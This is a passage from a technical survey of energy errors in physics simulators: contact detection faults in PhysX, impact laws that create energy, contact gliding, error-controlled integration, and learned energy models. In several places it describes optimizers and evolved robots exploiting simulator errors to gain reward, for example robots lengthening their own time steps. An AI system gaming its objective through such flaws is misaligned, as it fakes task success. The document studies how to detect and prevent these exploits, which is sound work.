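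Successful transfer is also weak evidence that the physics is right. Two engines with the same first-order integrator and the same time step would have the same frequency shift, so a push tuned to the false resonance would work in both. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro think the failures most likely came from differences in how the engines implement the dynamics, but their experiment doesn't show which differences mattered.

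None of these comparisons involves training the same optimizer under both a conservative and a non-conservative integrator and counting the exploits. To do this, an experimenter would change only the integrator, keeping the robot, contact model, reward, step size and amount of search the same. The experimenter would then replay the best plans in a reference simulation with much shorter steps and count those that lost most of their score. Logging the power balance would distinguish plans that had gained spurious energy from those that had relied only on the wrong timing. For chaotic tasks, the experimenter would also have to replay each plan in the original simulator from slightly different starting positions, because a plan that fails there too was already fragile.

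## Contact errors that a conservative integrator does not prevent

An experiment that compares integrators has to keep the contact model fixed, because contact produces its own energy errors. The theorem for symplectic integrators doesn't cover contact, because the ground's force on a foot switches on abruptly. In a rigid-body model the foot's velocity also jumps, and equations with such jumps need special care to integrate accurately, as Anderson and Revzen explain in *Rapid Integrator for a Class of Multi-Contact Systems* (2024). Many simulators avoid the jump by replacing the ground with a stiff spring, but the spring's force still has to switch on and off.

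A bouncing ball shows what the switching costs. Let a ball of mass 1 fly at speed v toward a floor at q = 0, without gravity, and let the floor push back with force −kq while q is negative. Semi-implicit Euler conserves the modified energy M as long as the ball is in the floor. However, the ball's first computed position inside the floor lies at some depth d between 0 and hv, depending on where the steps happen to fall. At that point

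M = v²/2 − (k/2)d(hv − d).

If the ball leaves at speed w, and its first computed position above the floor is at height f, the same formula holds with w and f in place of v and d. The bounce therefore changes the ball's kinetic energy by

(k/2)[f(hw − f) − d(hv − d)].

At ωh = 0.5, with ω = √k, the contact lasts about six steps. A ball that reaches the surface exactly at the end of a step bounces off with 4.5% more energy. If its first position in contact is about a fifth of a step's travel below the surface, it loses about 4%. Störmer–Verlet computes the same positions, so its higher order doesn't help. The error is at most about (ωh)²/4 of the energy, so it is small for short steps, but an optimizer that controls the timing of its landings can choose those that gain energy.

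This calculation assumes that the simulator correctly detects whether two bodies touch and uses the right force to push them apart. In practice, errors also arise in both steps.

### A false overlap in robot benchmarks

The best evidence on contact detection comes from *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, an audit of five simulated robot benchmarks by Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026). They investigated episodes in which a robot put an object in the right place and the simulator then threw it out again. They built a tool, SimuGuard, that records positions, velocities and contacts at every physics step and flags any object that starts moving at a contact faster than the robot's push or a fall could explain.

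To find the cause, SimuGuard rebuilds the scene and repeats the recorded motor commands from the first step, which reproduces the episode bit for bit. It must start from the beginning because PhysX, Nvidia's physics engine, can't exactly restore a saved state once bodies touch. The tool then repeats the episode with one physics setting changed, usually starting 0.1 seconds before the object jumps. Everything before the change is identical, so any later difference comes from that setting.

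In one episode of the RoboTwin benchmark, the LingBot-VA policy placed a 10-gram can in a basket and let go. In a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can gained 2.4 joules, enough to throw it 24 metres straight up, and the benchmark recorded a policy failure.

PhysX reported that the can was deep inside the basket's wall when the two were about 2 centimetres apart. To measure the distance between two solid pieces, the engine builds triangles from their corner points and rejects any that it classifies as too thin. Version 5.3.1 uses a fixed threshold that ignores the objects' size, so it rejects even a right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres. After rejecting a triangle, the program could return points that weren't the closest and then select a face pointing the wrong way. It then reported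 the gap plus the thickness of the wall piece as an overlap.

In 99 events with false contacts between the can and the basket, the median reported overlap was 21.5 millimetres. PhysX removes an overlap within one step, and moving 21.5 millimetres in a 4-millisecond step takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second. No integrator could have prevented this motion, because its energy came from a contact that didn't exist.

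The evidence for this cause is strong. Zhou and colleagues ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on the recorded positions, and it reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced. With the much smaller threshold of version 5.4.0, it produced none of them, while four real overlaps kept their depth. They then changed only this threshold in the simulator. On five tasks involving containers or stacked bowls, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 in the original engine. Episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0.

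The improvement in success is less certain than its cause. Of the 83 starting scenes that the two sets of episodes shared, 8 led to success only in the repaired engine and 2 only in the original. A split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time if the repair made no difference. With the repair, a second policy, HyVLA, went from 269 to 290 successes in 300 episodes, and its episodes with an artifact fell from 40 to 1. On 39 other tasks, the repair hardly changed LingBot-VA's score.

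Zhou and colleagues also tested real overlaps by releasing the can from rest, with no robot, at 300 positions in and around the basket's walls. The table gives the share of cans that flew off, their exit speed, and the time over which the engine removed the overlap.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed (m/s) | Removal time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 | 2.6 |
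| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 | 1.4 |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 | 16.5 |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 | 169 |
| MuJoCo, default settings | 5% | 0.56 | 38.6 |
| MuJoCo, stiffer contact | 42% | 1.99 | 10.6 |

More solver iterations nearly doubled the exit speed, probably because the solver came closer to satisfying a constraint that the whole overlap be removed at once. Capping the separation speed works better but can interfere with ordinary contact. With the 1 m/s cap on for whole episodes, LingBot-VA's success rate on one basket task fell from 90% to 50%.

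MuJoCo's gentler response also shows in the benchmarks that use it. The audit flagged 7 of 700 episodes in these benchmarks, none with an object moving faster than 1.6 metres per second. But in one benchmark, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting scenes had objects partly inside the floor or table, so MuJoCo pushed them out before the robot acted.

These artifacts mostly hurt the policies. Of the 59 LingBot-VA episodes with an artifact on the five tasks, 40 ended in failure, though in some episodes the thrown can landed back in the basket. The audit therefore found an error that adds energy to the simulation, but it did not find an optimizer exploiting that error. If a designer rewarded throwing distance in the same engine, a search could produce policies that rest objects against thin walls, much as Sims's jumpers evolved to knock their corners together.

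The audit would also have missed smaller gains. The detector ignores objects moving slower than 0.5 metres per second and compares speeds instead of calculating work. Its flags also need human review, because on two of the other benchmarks, fewer than a third of the flags that people checked were real artifacts.

### Impact laws that create energy

Even if a simulator detects a collision correctly, it can add energy when it computes the rebound using both Newton's restitution rule and Coulomb's friction law. Newton's rule reverses the speed at which two bodies approach and multiplies it by a coefficient e, which ranges from 0 (no rebound) to 1 (rebound at the full approach speed). Coulomb's law limits the sideways force to μ times the force pressing the surfaces together, where μ is the friction coefficient. The two rules together can increase the total kinetic energy, even though neither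 appears to do so by itself.

For example, let a uniform rod with a mass of 1 kilogram and a length of 2 metres fall onto a floor. It tilts at 45 degrees with its lower end on the left, and it moves to the right at 0.6 metres per second and down at 1 metre per second without spinning. Let e = 1 and μ = 0.7. The floor gives the lower end an upward impulse N and a friction impulse T to the right. Because these impulses also turn the rod, they change the end's velocity by

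2.5T − 1.5N to the right, and 2.5N − 1.5T upward.

The upward impulse alone therefore pushes the end to the left. Under Newton's rule, the upward velocity must change from −1 to +1. Friction is strong enough to stop the sliding, so the rightward velocity changes from 0.6 to 0. Solving the two equations gives N = 1.025 and T = 0.375, with T well within the friction limit of 0.7N.

Each impulse does work equal to the impulse times the average velocity of the rod's end before and after the impact. That average is zero in the upward direction and 0.3 in the sideways direction, so friction does 0.375 × 0.3 = 0.11 joules of work on the rod. This raises the rod's kinetic energy from 0.68 to 0.79 joules, a gain of 17%, although friction should only remove energy from a body on a fixed floor.

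During a real impact, friction would push left while the end was sliding right, and could push right only once the sliding had stopped. Newton's rule uses only the velocities before and after the impact, so the calculation treats friction as if it had pushed right throughout. With a coefficient of restitution e, the energy changes by 0.3125e² − 0.2 joules, which is a gain whenever e is above 0.8. This change doesn't depend on the step size, so neither shorter steps nor a better integrator between impacts would remove the gain.

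Glocker (2013), in *Energetic consistency conditions for standard impacts Part II*, credits Thomas Kane with first observing this energy gain, in a double pendulum striking a rough surface. Glocker (2012), in *Energetic consistency conditions for standard impacts Part I*, had traced the pendulum's gain to a mechanism that also appears in a simpler system of two masses connected by a clutch that lets them slide in only one direction. Energy can appear when the contact has a rebound coefficient above zero while the clutch, or the friction, has a coefficient of zero. Setting the contact's rebound coefficient to zero as well removes the problem but also eliminates bouncing.

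*On Solving the Dynamics of Constrained Rigid Multi-Body Systems with Kinematic Loops*, a 2025 work on multibody solvers, still adds Newton's restitution rule to a contact model with Coulomb friction. Whether a simulation gains energy depends on the bodies and on the coefficients the user chooses. *The Bounds on the Coefficients of Restitution* derives an upper limit below 1 on Newton's coefficient for a rigid pendulum striking a fixed surface.

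William Stronge proposed defining restitution by energy instead of speed, comparing the work the normal force does as the bodies spring apart with the work it absorbed as they pressed together. *The Painleve paradox in contact mechanics* (2016) explains that this definition prevents an impact from adding energy. With a coefficient of 1, the normal force returns all the work it absorbed, so only friction can remove energy, while a smaller coefficient means the normal force removes some too. Applying the rule to a rough contact requires tracking the sliding throughout the collision. For the rod above, a coefficient of 1 then gives an upward speed of 0.72 metres per second instead of 1, and the rod loses about 6% of its energy to friction instead of gaining 17%.

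An older alternative, Poisson's rule, fixes the ratio of the rebound impulse to the compression impulse. Glocker proves that it can't add energy in a system with one frictional contact, but gives an example with more contacts in which it does. In the literature he surveyed in 2013, he found no work applying Stronge's energy-based rule to multiple contacts with friction, although robot hands and walking machines usually have several.

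### Objects that hover while they slide

Some contact models put bodies in the wrong positions without obviously adding energy. Friction makes contact equations hard to solve because the friction force depends on the normal force, and the program has to find both together. Many robot simulators therefore use a convex model, which changes the problem slightly so that a solver can reliably find its single best solution.

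The change has a side effect. Two touching bodies should only have to avoid moving closer together. A convex model can instead require g/h plus their separation speed to be at least μs, where g is the gap between them and s is their sliding speed. A sliding box then rises until

g = hμs.

With μ = 0.5 and a step of 10 milliseconds, the box sliding at 1 metre per second hovers 5 millimetres above the floor. A step of 1 millisecond reduces the gap to 0.5 millimetres.

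Kurtz and Castro (2025), in *CENIC*, call this effect gliding and note that shorter steps don't always remove it. In convex models with soft contact, including MuJoCo's, the gap also grows with contact damping, and shortening the step does not remove that part. If the damping force equals the contact stiffness times the normal speed times a time constant τ, the extra gap is about τμs. For τ = 20 milliseconds, the same box would hover 10 millimetres higher.

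An optimizer could use such a gap to slide a foot over a low edge that should have stopped it, and could clear a higher edge by sliding faster. Kurtz and Castro cite work that found gliding unacceptable for simulating four-legged robots. Kurtz and Castro avoid gliding by calculating the friction limit from the normal force at the start of the time step. The problem remains convex, and the remaining error disappears as the time step shrinks.

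### Controlling the error instead of the energy

CENIC, the integrator that Kurtz and Castro built on this contact model, is an alternative to conservation by construction. The user sets an error tolerance, and CENIC chooses each step size to stay within it. It advances the scene once with a full step and again with two half-steps, then compares the positions. If they differ by more than the tolerance, it rejects the step and tries a shorter one. Otherwise it keeps the half-step result and uses the difference to choose the next step size.

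Comparing only positions makes the simulation faster, because velocities change so abruptly in an impact that comparing them would force the program to take tiny steps. The convex contact model also helps, because the solver can find a solution even for a long step. Earlier error-controlled integrators often had to shorten the step during a complicated contact just because they failed to solve their equations.

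Kurtz and Castro tested CENIC on a recording of a real, remotely controlled robot. The robot dropped a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a thin-walled bin, then emptied the bin onto a wire dish rack. They replayed its motion in simulation, once with error control and once with fixed steps. Speeds are multiples of real time, so at a speed of 2, ten simulated seconds take five seconds to compute.

| Error tolerance | Speed | Visible artifacts | Fixed step | Speed | Visible artifacts |
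|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | Yes | 20 ms | 1.0 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | Yes | 10 ms | 1.8 | Yes |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | No | 2 ms | 0.43 | Yes |
| 0.0001 | 1.3 | No | 1 ms | 0.21 | No |

The fastest error-controlled run without visible artifacts was about 16 times as fast as the only fixed-step run without them. It took short steps when the objects hit the rack and longer ones as they settled. This is good evidence that error control can be practical for contact, although a run without visible artifacts may still contain errors that an optimizer could exploit. In a separate test with a gripped peg, an older error-controlled method produced positions that looked right but contact forces that were noisy, and the peg later fell when it should have stayed in the grip.

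CENIC doesn't conserve energy in a bounce. Kurtz and Castro simulated a ball dropped from 1 metre with no modelled dissipation, and it lost energy in proportion to the step size. A second-order version of CENIC lost much less, but it was 5 to 20 times slower in a scene with 20 hard objects falling into a box. They chose the first-order version, partly because strict energy conservation "is rarely a critical requirement for robotics simulation". That is reasonable for robots that handle kitchenware, but a user checking whether a controller is stable has more reason to worry about missing energy.

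The objection from advocates of conservative integrators is stronger for free motion. Without contact or other constraints, CENIC's first-order method becomes semi-implicit Euler, whose energy bound depends on a fixed step. For the spring, a full step and two half-steps differ by about h²k|q|/4, which is largest at the ends of the swing. CENIC therefore takes shorter steps near the ends and longer ones through the middle, which adds energy to the spring, as the earlier example with steps of 0.1 and 0.05 showed.

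An idealised version of the rule at first adds nearly 2% to the spring's energy in each half-swing when ω = 1 radian per second, the amplitude is 1, the tolerance is 0.001 and the longest allowed step is 0.1 seconds. It still adds about 0.5% when the tolerance is 100 times tighter. Friction with a damping ratio of 0.3% would absorb the larger gain, so the gain matters mainly for bodies that swing almost freely for a long time.

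Error control makes it possible to test whether a plan depends on numerical error, which an energy bound can't do. Kurtz and Castro distinguish numerical error, the error in solving the model's equations, from modelling error, the difference between those equations and the real system. CENIC's result approaches the exact motion of the model as the tolerance tightens, so if a plan's score then collapses, the plan depended on numerical error. This test would also expose false resonances and late arrivals that don't show up in an energy log.

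The separation works only if the program computes the geometry correctly. Suppose a detection fault like the one in PhysX reported an overlap of 21.5 millimetres in a soft-contact model with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, the value Kurtz and Castro used for their hard objects. The false overlap would act as a compressed spring storing 23 joules, and an accurate integrator would convert that energy into motion. A tighter tolerance can't correct this, because the false overlap is part of the equations being solved.

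Error control can also miss a contact entirely. If a small ball moves so fast that a thin wire lies between its computed positions, the full step and the half-steps agree, and the program accepts the result. Kurtz and Castro acknowledge that CENIC doesn't guarantee that thin objects won't penetrate each other, and they recommend a tolerance slightly smaller than the smallest important feature in the scene. Basing the step size on the estimated error is still much safer than basing it on the number of cells in a body, which let Cheney's robots lengthen their own time steps.

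### Contact methods that keep the conservative structure

Supporters of structure-preserving methods can reply that the bouncing ball gained energy only because the integrator ignored the moment of impact. A variational collision integrator solves for the impact time along with the positions, making the discrete action stationary with respect to both. Stationarity with respect to the impact time requires the ball to have the same energy just before and just after an elastic bounce, which removes the 4.5% energy gain wherever the time steps fall relative to the impact.

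Researchers have extended conservative methods beyond perfect bounces. Glocker's survey describes energy-preserving integrators that include explicit impact laws and handle partly elastic impacts, with or without friction. This answers much of the objection that conservation and contact are incompatible. But locating every impact takes a lot of computation when a pile of objects collides many times within a few milliseconds, and the method still relies on the designer's choice of impact law.

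The variational integrator in *Linear-Time Contact and Friction Dynamics in Maximal Coordinates using Variational Integrators* (Brüdigam, Janeva and colleagues, 2021) requires every contact point to be on or above the floor at the end of each step, instead of searching for impact times. It allows a contact force only if the point is on the floor at the end of the step, and it applies friction in the direction that removes kinetic energy fastest. A ball dropped in such a simulator slows just enough to reach the floor at the end of a step and then stops, so it gains no energy and, like the robot feet in Dojo, doesn't sink into the floor.

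Because this method enforces contact through positions, it is vulnerable to errors in measured distance. If a can were wrongly measured as 21.5 millimetres inside a wall, the method would have to move it out by the end of the step. With a step of 4 milliseconds, the can would leave at 5.4 metres per second, the same speed as calculated for PhysX.

Asynchronous contact mechanics gives each contact force its own time step. Stiff forces can then act often without slowing the rest of the simulation, and because each force can keep a fixed step, the step sizes don't have to change with the body's motion as they do under error control. Kurtz and Castro object that the method doesn't estimate its error, so it can't guarantee accuracy. This is a fair criticism for anyone who needs the right trajectory, but it isn't a reason to reject the method for controlling energy.

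Other methods guarantee that bodies never intersect, so the simulator never has to correct a real overlap. Zhou and colleagues tested one of them, Rigid IPC, on 13 difficult contact scenes without a robot or friction, and ran the same scenes in MuJoCo and PhysX. In one scene, a heavy cube landed on a light one. PhysX let them overlap by 32 millimetres and then shot the light cube out at 63 metres per second, 4.7 times the highest speed a fall could explain. The smaller detection threshold made no difference because this overlap was real. In Rigid IPC, the two cubes came to rest, and nothing moved faster than 3 metres per second.

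The guarantee against intersections clearly helps in that scene, but MuJoCo also completed all 13 without an impossible speed, so soft contact was enough there. Preventing intersections doesn't determine how much energy a collision should return or how strong friction should be. A program would also need an energetically consistent impact law, and enforcing either the guarantee or the law would require correct distances between the bodies.

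## Learned and misspecified models that conserve the wrong energy

Even without contacts, a simulation whose integrator conserves energy exactly can predict the wrong motion if its energy function is wrong. Suppose a pendulum has a light rod 1 metre long, but the rod in the model is 0.9 metres long. A bob released from rest at 60 degrees from the vertical reaches the bottom at a speed of √(2gL(1 − cos 60°)), where L is the length of the rod. That is 3.13 metres per second for the real pendulum and 2.97 for the model. A check against a safety limit of 3 metres per second would therefore pass in simulation even though the real pendulum exceeds the limit.

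The model's energy stays at exactly 4.41 joules, when it should be 4.91. The model also swings 5.4% too fast, so after about nine swings, or 20 seconds, it is half a cycle ahead.

Numerical checks can't detect this error. The model's own power balance holds, and a smaller time step only brings the simulation closer to the exact motion of a pendulum that is too short.

If the model leaves out friction, conserving energy is an error. A real pendulum with a damping ratio of 1% has 28% of its energy left after ten small swings, while a frictionless model still has all of it. A plan that builds up a swing early and uses it later would rely on energy that the real machine has lost.

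A wrong mass can be hard to notice. A freely swinging pendulum moves the same way whatever its mass, so a model with twice the true mass fits a recording of free swings perfectly. The error appears only when a motor pushes the pendulum, because the push changes the real pendulum's speed twice as much as the model predicts.

### Networks that learn an energy function

An engineer chooses the pendulum's length, but a neural network has to learn the motion from recordings. An ordinary network takes the present state and action and predicts the next state, and nothing in its design stops it from predicting free energy. A Hamiltonian network instead takes positions q and momenta p and produces a single number, Ĥ(q, p), which serves as the energy. The program then obtains the motion from the slopes of this function:

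dq/dt = ∂Ĥ/∂p, dp/dt = −∂Ĥ/∂q.

Training adjusts Ĥ until these rates, or the paths they produce, match the recordings. Along any such path, Ĥ changes at the rate

(∂Ĥ/∂q)(∂Ĥ/∂p) − (∂Ĥ/∂p)(∂Ĥ/∂q) = 0.

The two terms cancel for any function Ĥ, even one represented by an untrained network, so conserving Ĥ is no evidence that a Hamiltonian network has learned the right energy.

Lagrangian networks work with velocities instead of momenta, which suits robots because their sensors measure velocities more directly. In the version that Ramesh and Ravindran (2022) use in *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, one network learns the potential energy V(q). Another learns a triangular matrix, and multiplying this matrix by its own transpose gives the mass matrix M(q), which ensures that the kinetic energy is never negative. The acceleration is then

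q̈ = M⁻¹(τ − Cq̇ − G),

where τ is the motor torque, G is the slope of V, and the term with C accounts for inertia that changes with the robot's pose. Because the torque enters separately, the model's energy can change only by the work of the motors.

This holds exactly only in continuous time. Ramesh and Ravindran advance the model with a second-order Runge–Kutta method, which is not structure-preserving. They predict only 16 steps at a time, so little energy error can accumulate from the integrator.

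### Planning with Lagrangian and ordinary networks

Ramesh and Ravindran compared the two kinds of network on seven simulated machines without friction or contact. Their program repeatedly collected data from the machine, fitted a model to that data, and improved a policy on short trajectories generated by the model. It used the model's gradients to calculate how to change each action, so it could in principle exploit any error in the model.

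They then generated 10,000 imagined trajectories for each machine and measured the energy error as the gap between the change in energy and the work done by the motors. The Lagrangian network had a much smaller energy error on every machine. The table gives the trajectory error (the sum of the errors in the predicted states over 16 steps) and the average return (the total reward per episode). The Lyapunov exponent λ is the rate at which small errors grow, and a negative value means they shrink.

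| Machine | Lyapunov exponent | Trajectory error: ordinary / Lagrangian | Return: ordinary / Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (two-link arm) | −0.01 | 1.10 / 0.20 | 943 / 943 |
| Pendulum | −0.08 | 0.69 / 0.11 | 787 / 787 |
| Pole on a cart | −0.16 | 0.51 / 0.16 | 899 / 900 |
| Two poles on a cart | 0.32 | 2.62 / 0.97 | 786 / 828 |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | 0.43 | 4.90 / 2.21 | 765 / 912 |
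| Three poles on a cart | 0.81 | 18.25 / 1.36 | 757 / 917 |
| Three-link acrobot | 0.62 | 16.03 / 2.82 | 740 / 929 |

On the three machines with negative exponents, the Lagrangian network predicted the motion three to six times more accurately, but the policies earned almost the same return. On the other four, the network raised the return, and on the last three only the Lagrangian version of the algorithm solved the task. That version also needed a quarter to a half as much data from the machine.

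These results show that a physically structured model can greatly improve planning when errors grow quickly. They don't show that energy conservation was the reason, because the Lagrangian network also made single-step errors 7 to 32 times smaller. The experiments also didn't measure exploitation directly, which would require comparing each policy's return in the imagined trajectories with its return on the machine.

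### Which part of the structure helps

Other tests from the same period found less benefit. In *Which priors matter?* (2021), Botev, Jaegle and colleagues compared models on 17 image datasets of springs, pendulums, orbiting bodies, molecules, simple games and views of a room. Each model inferred a hidden state from five images and learned to predict the next 60. The researchers then measured how long each model's predictions stayed close to the true images over sequences of 256 to 1,000 steps.

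The main alternative to the physical models was a neural ODE, a network that outputs rates of change directly instead of deriving them from an energy function. On images of a frictionless pendulum, the Hamiltonian model's predictions stayed accurate for 11% of the test sequence, the Lagrangian model's for 15%, and the neural ODE's for 26%. The neural ODE's figure rose to 45% when Botev's team trained it to predict both forwards and backwards in time. That version gave the best forward predictions on 11 of the 17 datasets, even though the Hamiltonian model used leapfrog, a form of the symplectic Störmer–Verlet method.

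The conservative models did particularly badly with friction. On images of springs with friction and varying masses, the ordinary neural ODE stayed accurate for 98% of the sequence, compared with 41% for the Hamiltonian model and 0% for the Lagrangian one. Training in both directions also did badly, at 26%.

Scores varied widely between test sequences, and a threshold on image error is a rough way to judge motion. The Hamiltonian model did outperform both neural ODEs on one of the games, and Botev and colleagues found that when a physical model learned a system well, its long predictions were more consistent.

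Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause of such differences in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. They gave the models the true states of simulated pendulum chains and spring pendulums, and tested predictions 20 times longer than those used in training. Hamiltonian networks predicted the motion better than plain neural ODEs. But they conserved the true energy no better than neural ODEs with the same prediction error, and in both kinds of model the error in the true energy grew roughly in proportion to time.

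This happens because training constrains only the slopes of Ĥ. A slope error of 0.1 joules per metre has little effect in any single step, but over 10 metres it can add up to an error of one joule in the learned energy. The network then keeps Ĥ constant while the true energy changes.

Gruver and colleagues also tested the symplectic property separately by training neural ODEs with a penalty for violating it. They found no consistent improvement in long predictions, even when the violation was very small. A simpler constraint helped most. They built in the fact that velocity is the rate of change of position, so the network had to learn only the acceleration. With this change, neural ODEs performed close to Hamiltonian networks on many systems. They still did worse on systems described by joint angles, where the energy is a much simpler function to learn than the accelerations.

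On damped systems, Hamiltonian networks without a friction term fitted the data poorly, while the neural ODE with this simple structure did well. For prediction, most of the benefit seems to come from features largely unrelated to conservation. An optimizer tests a model differently because it selects its trajectories instead of taking typical ones. With the motors off, a Hamiltonian network can't gain learned energy by going around a loop, but a plain neural ODE has no such guarantee.

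### A 2026 test of exact invariants

The most direct recent test is a preprint by Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*. An invariant is a formula whose value the physics fixes. For example, cos²θ + sin²θ must equal 1 for any joint angle θ, and a machine's energy must stay constant when nothing does work on it. Most of the experiments used Acrobot, a two-link pendulum driven only at its middle joint, from Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement-learning tasks. Acrobot's energy can be written exactly as an eight-term polynomial in the six numbers the agent observes.

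They trained 84 networks to predict Acrobot's motion, using a training penalty for breaking the invariants. They tried seven weights on the penalty, including zero, and for each weight trained 12 networks that varied in size, amount of data and random seed. They then counted the steps before each network's predicted motion differed from the true motion by more than a set amount.

Without the penalty, the networks lasted 45.9 steps on average, and no penalty weight improved on this. The smallest weight, 0.001, reduced the average by 0.1 steps, which is indistinguishable from no effect. A weight of 1 reduced it by 4 steps, a weight of 10 by 20, and a weight of 100 by 37. With a different error threshold, the three smallest weights sometimes appeared to help slightly, but weights of 10 and 100 still caused large reductions.

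With a penalty weight of 100, the single-step error was 64 times as large as without the penalty, but violations of the invariants over a long prediction fell by only 21%. Among the networks trained without the penalty, single-step error correlated more strongly with long-term accuracy (rank correlation 0.93) than the violations did (0.77).

A prediction can satisfy every invariant and still be wrong. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael prove that when the invariants leave more freedom than the machine has, a model can predict states that satisfy all of them but that the machine can't reach.

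The penalty only discouraged violations, whereas a Hamiltonian network or an energy-conserving integrator rules out changes in its own energy by construction. The result is therefore good evidence against adding such a penalty to a small general-purpose network, but weaker evidence about methods that build conservation in.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also used the energy formula for reward shaping, which gives the agent extra reward as a hint during training. They defined Φ(s) = −|E(s) − E\*|, where E(s) is the energy in state s and E\* is the energy of Acrobot standing upright. They added γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where s' is the new state and γ is 1 or slightly less. The agent therefore gets extra reward for bringing its energy closer to E\*, and a theorem guarantees that hints of this form don't change which policies are best.

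Acrobot normally gives the agent a reward of −1 per step until it swings up, so a return closer to zero is better. The average return during training was −147.8 without shaping and −91.3 when shaping used the correct energy. The researchers then repeated the training with energy formulas recovered from models in which the lower link was too heavy. Mass errors of 10%, 30% and 100% gave returns of −90.8, −88.6 and −90.8, as good as the correct formula. Only a 300% error gave a noticeably worse return, −100.5. Shaping with random polynomials did worse on average than no shaping, so the agent was using physical information in the energy formula.

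In all these runs the agent practised in a simulator with the correct mass. The runs therefore show that a badly wrong hint can still be useful, but not that a plan made in a simulator with twice the mass would work on the real machine. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael sensibly conclude that successful training is a poor test of the physics, because an agent can learn despite an error and the error can go unnoticed.

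### Using the right formula to find the wrong model

The invariants were much more useful for finding faults. A simulator with a wrong mass conserves its own energy, so checking that energy doesn't expose the error. But a checker that has the correct energy formula can apply it to the simulated states. In the pendulum example, the model reaches the bottom at 3.30 radians per second, where the formula for the real 1-metre pendulum gives 5.45 joules, up from 4.91 joules at the start. This 11% rise shows that the model's energy function is wrong, even though the model conserves it perfectly.

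Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tested this idea on 15 faults that they put into their own versions of Acrobot and Reacher. Seven were wrong constants, such as a link mass of 1.3 instead of 1 or gravity of 9.81 instead of 9.8. The others were two errors in the equations of motion, two poor choices of integrator or step size, and four errors in the observations. Without measurement noise, the method identified the broken invariants for all 15 faults. It raised no false alarms on two correct simulators or in 500 further comparisons between correct versions of Acrobot.

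The method then searched for a change to one constant that would explain each broken invariant. It identified the right constant for all seven wrong-constant faults and recovered its value to about one part in ten million. When the fault was explicit Euler in place of a Runge–Kutta method, it correctly found that no single constant could explain the data. The simulator's energy log can't be used to tell these faults apart, because it shows energy error for the bad integrator but none for the wrong mass.

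With measurement noise of one part in a thousand, the method still located 12 of the 15 faults but identified the right constant for only two of the seven, so it is better suited to simulators than to recordings from real robots. Its advantage comes mainly from knowing the right formulas. A simple comparison of two simulators started from identical states detected all 15 faults but did not identify the broken invariants. A standard statistical test located 14 when given the measured violations of each formula.

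The integrator limits how small a modelling error this check can find. Gymnasium's Acrobot uses a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method with a step of 0.2 seconds. Its energy drifts by 0.355% over 100 simulated seconds, enough to hide even large errors in the model.

| Step size | Relative energy drift | Smallest error located in a link's mass or length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s (as supplied) | 0.00355 | None, even at 30% |
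| 0.05 s | 0.0000042 | 0.1% or less |
| 0.01 s | 0.000000015 | 0.1% or less |

Relative drift can also understate the error. Acrobot's formula sets the energy to zero at the height of the pivot, so the machine has −19.6 joules when it hangs at rest. In a separate 40-second run at the supplied step, it started with −19.36 joules, and the reported relative drift of 0.00065 was equal to 0.013 joules. That was about 5% of the energy in the swing, because the machine started with only 0.24 joules more than it has at rest.

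A symplectic integrator could help here, though it can't correct a wrong model. The Runge–Kutta method with a step of 0.2 seconds loses 0.5% of the energy in the faster mode of Acrobot's small swings, about 2.8 radians per second, in under three seconds. With the same number of force evaluations, Störmer–Verlet would use a step of 0.05 seconds and keep that mode's energy within 0.5%. For large swings, a symplectic method would have to solve an equation at each step, so shortening the Runge–Kutta step may be easier.

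Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also compared 350 pairs of published software releases across 11 environments and found no evidence of changed physics. In 13 of the pairs, an inverted double pendulum started from the same state in both releases, but its motion ended up differing by between 0.045 and 10. After one step, the difference was at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the size of a rounding error. In one pair that they traced, it grew tenfold every 32 steps, as it would in a chaotic system. An auditor who looked only at the end of the run would have wrongly reported a change in the physics.

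They did find a small inconsistency in Reacher, whose observations combine joint angles from the end of a step with fingertip positions from an earlier moment. The mismatch is about six parts in a billion, too small to affect results. All these tests involve small machines without contact. The researchers also searched for invariants in two simulated running robots and correctly found none, because motors, damping and ground contact keep changing the robots' energy and momentum.

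### Learned forces with no energy function behind them

Some learned models have no energy function to conserve. They predict the force on each particle directly, and these forces may do net work when the particles move around a closed loop.

For example, suppose a particle of unit mass moves in a plane, held to the centre by a spring of stiffness k. A learned model adds a small sideways force of size εr, where r is the distance from the centre, always pushing anticlockwise. If the particle circles anticlockwise at radius r, the sideways force does work

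εr × 2πr = 2πεr²

on each circuit. The particle's energy is kr², so it gains a fraction 2πε/k. With a sideways force only 1% as large as the spring force, that is about 6% per circuit, and the energy doubles in about 11 circuits. A particle going clockwise loses energy at the same rate, so an optimizer could choose the profitable direction.

The step size doesn't appear in this calculation, so shortening the step would not reduce the gain. A symplectic integrator can't prevent the gain either, because without an energy function there is no modified energy for the integrator to conserve.

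Chemists have met this problem in simulations of atoms. A model that learns an energy function has to differentiate it to find the forces, and according to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), this takes two to three times as long as predicting the forces directly. *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (2025) reports that direct-force models also had the best accuracy on three major benchmarks, but that energy drifted significantly in simulations that used them.

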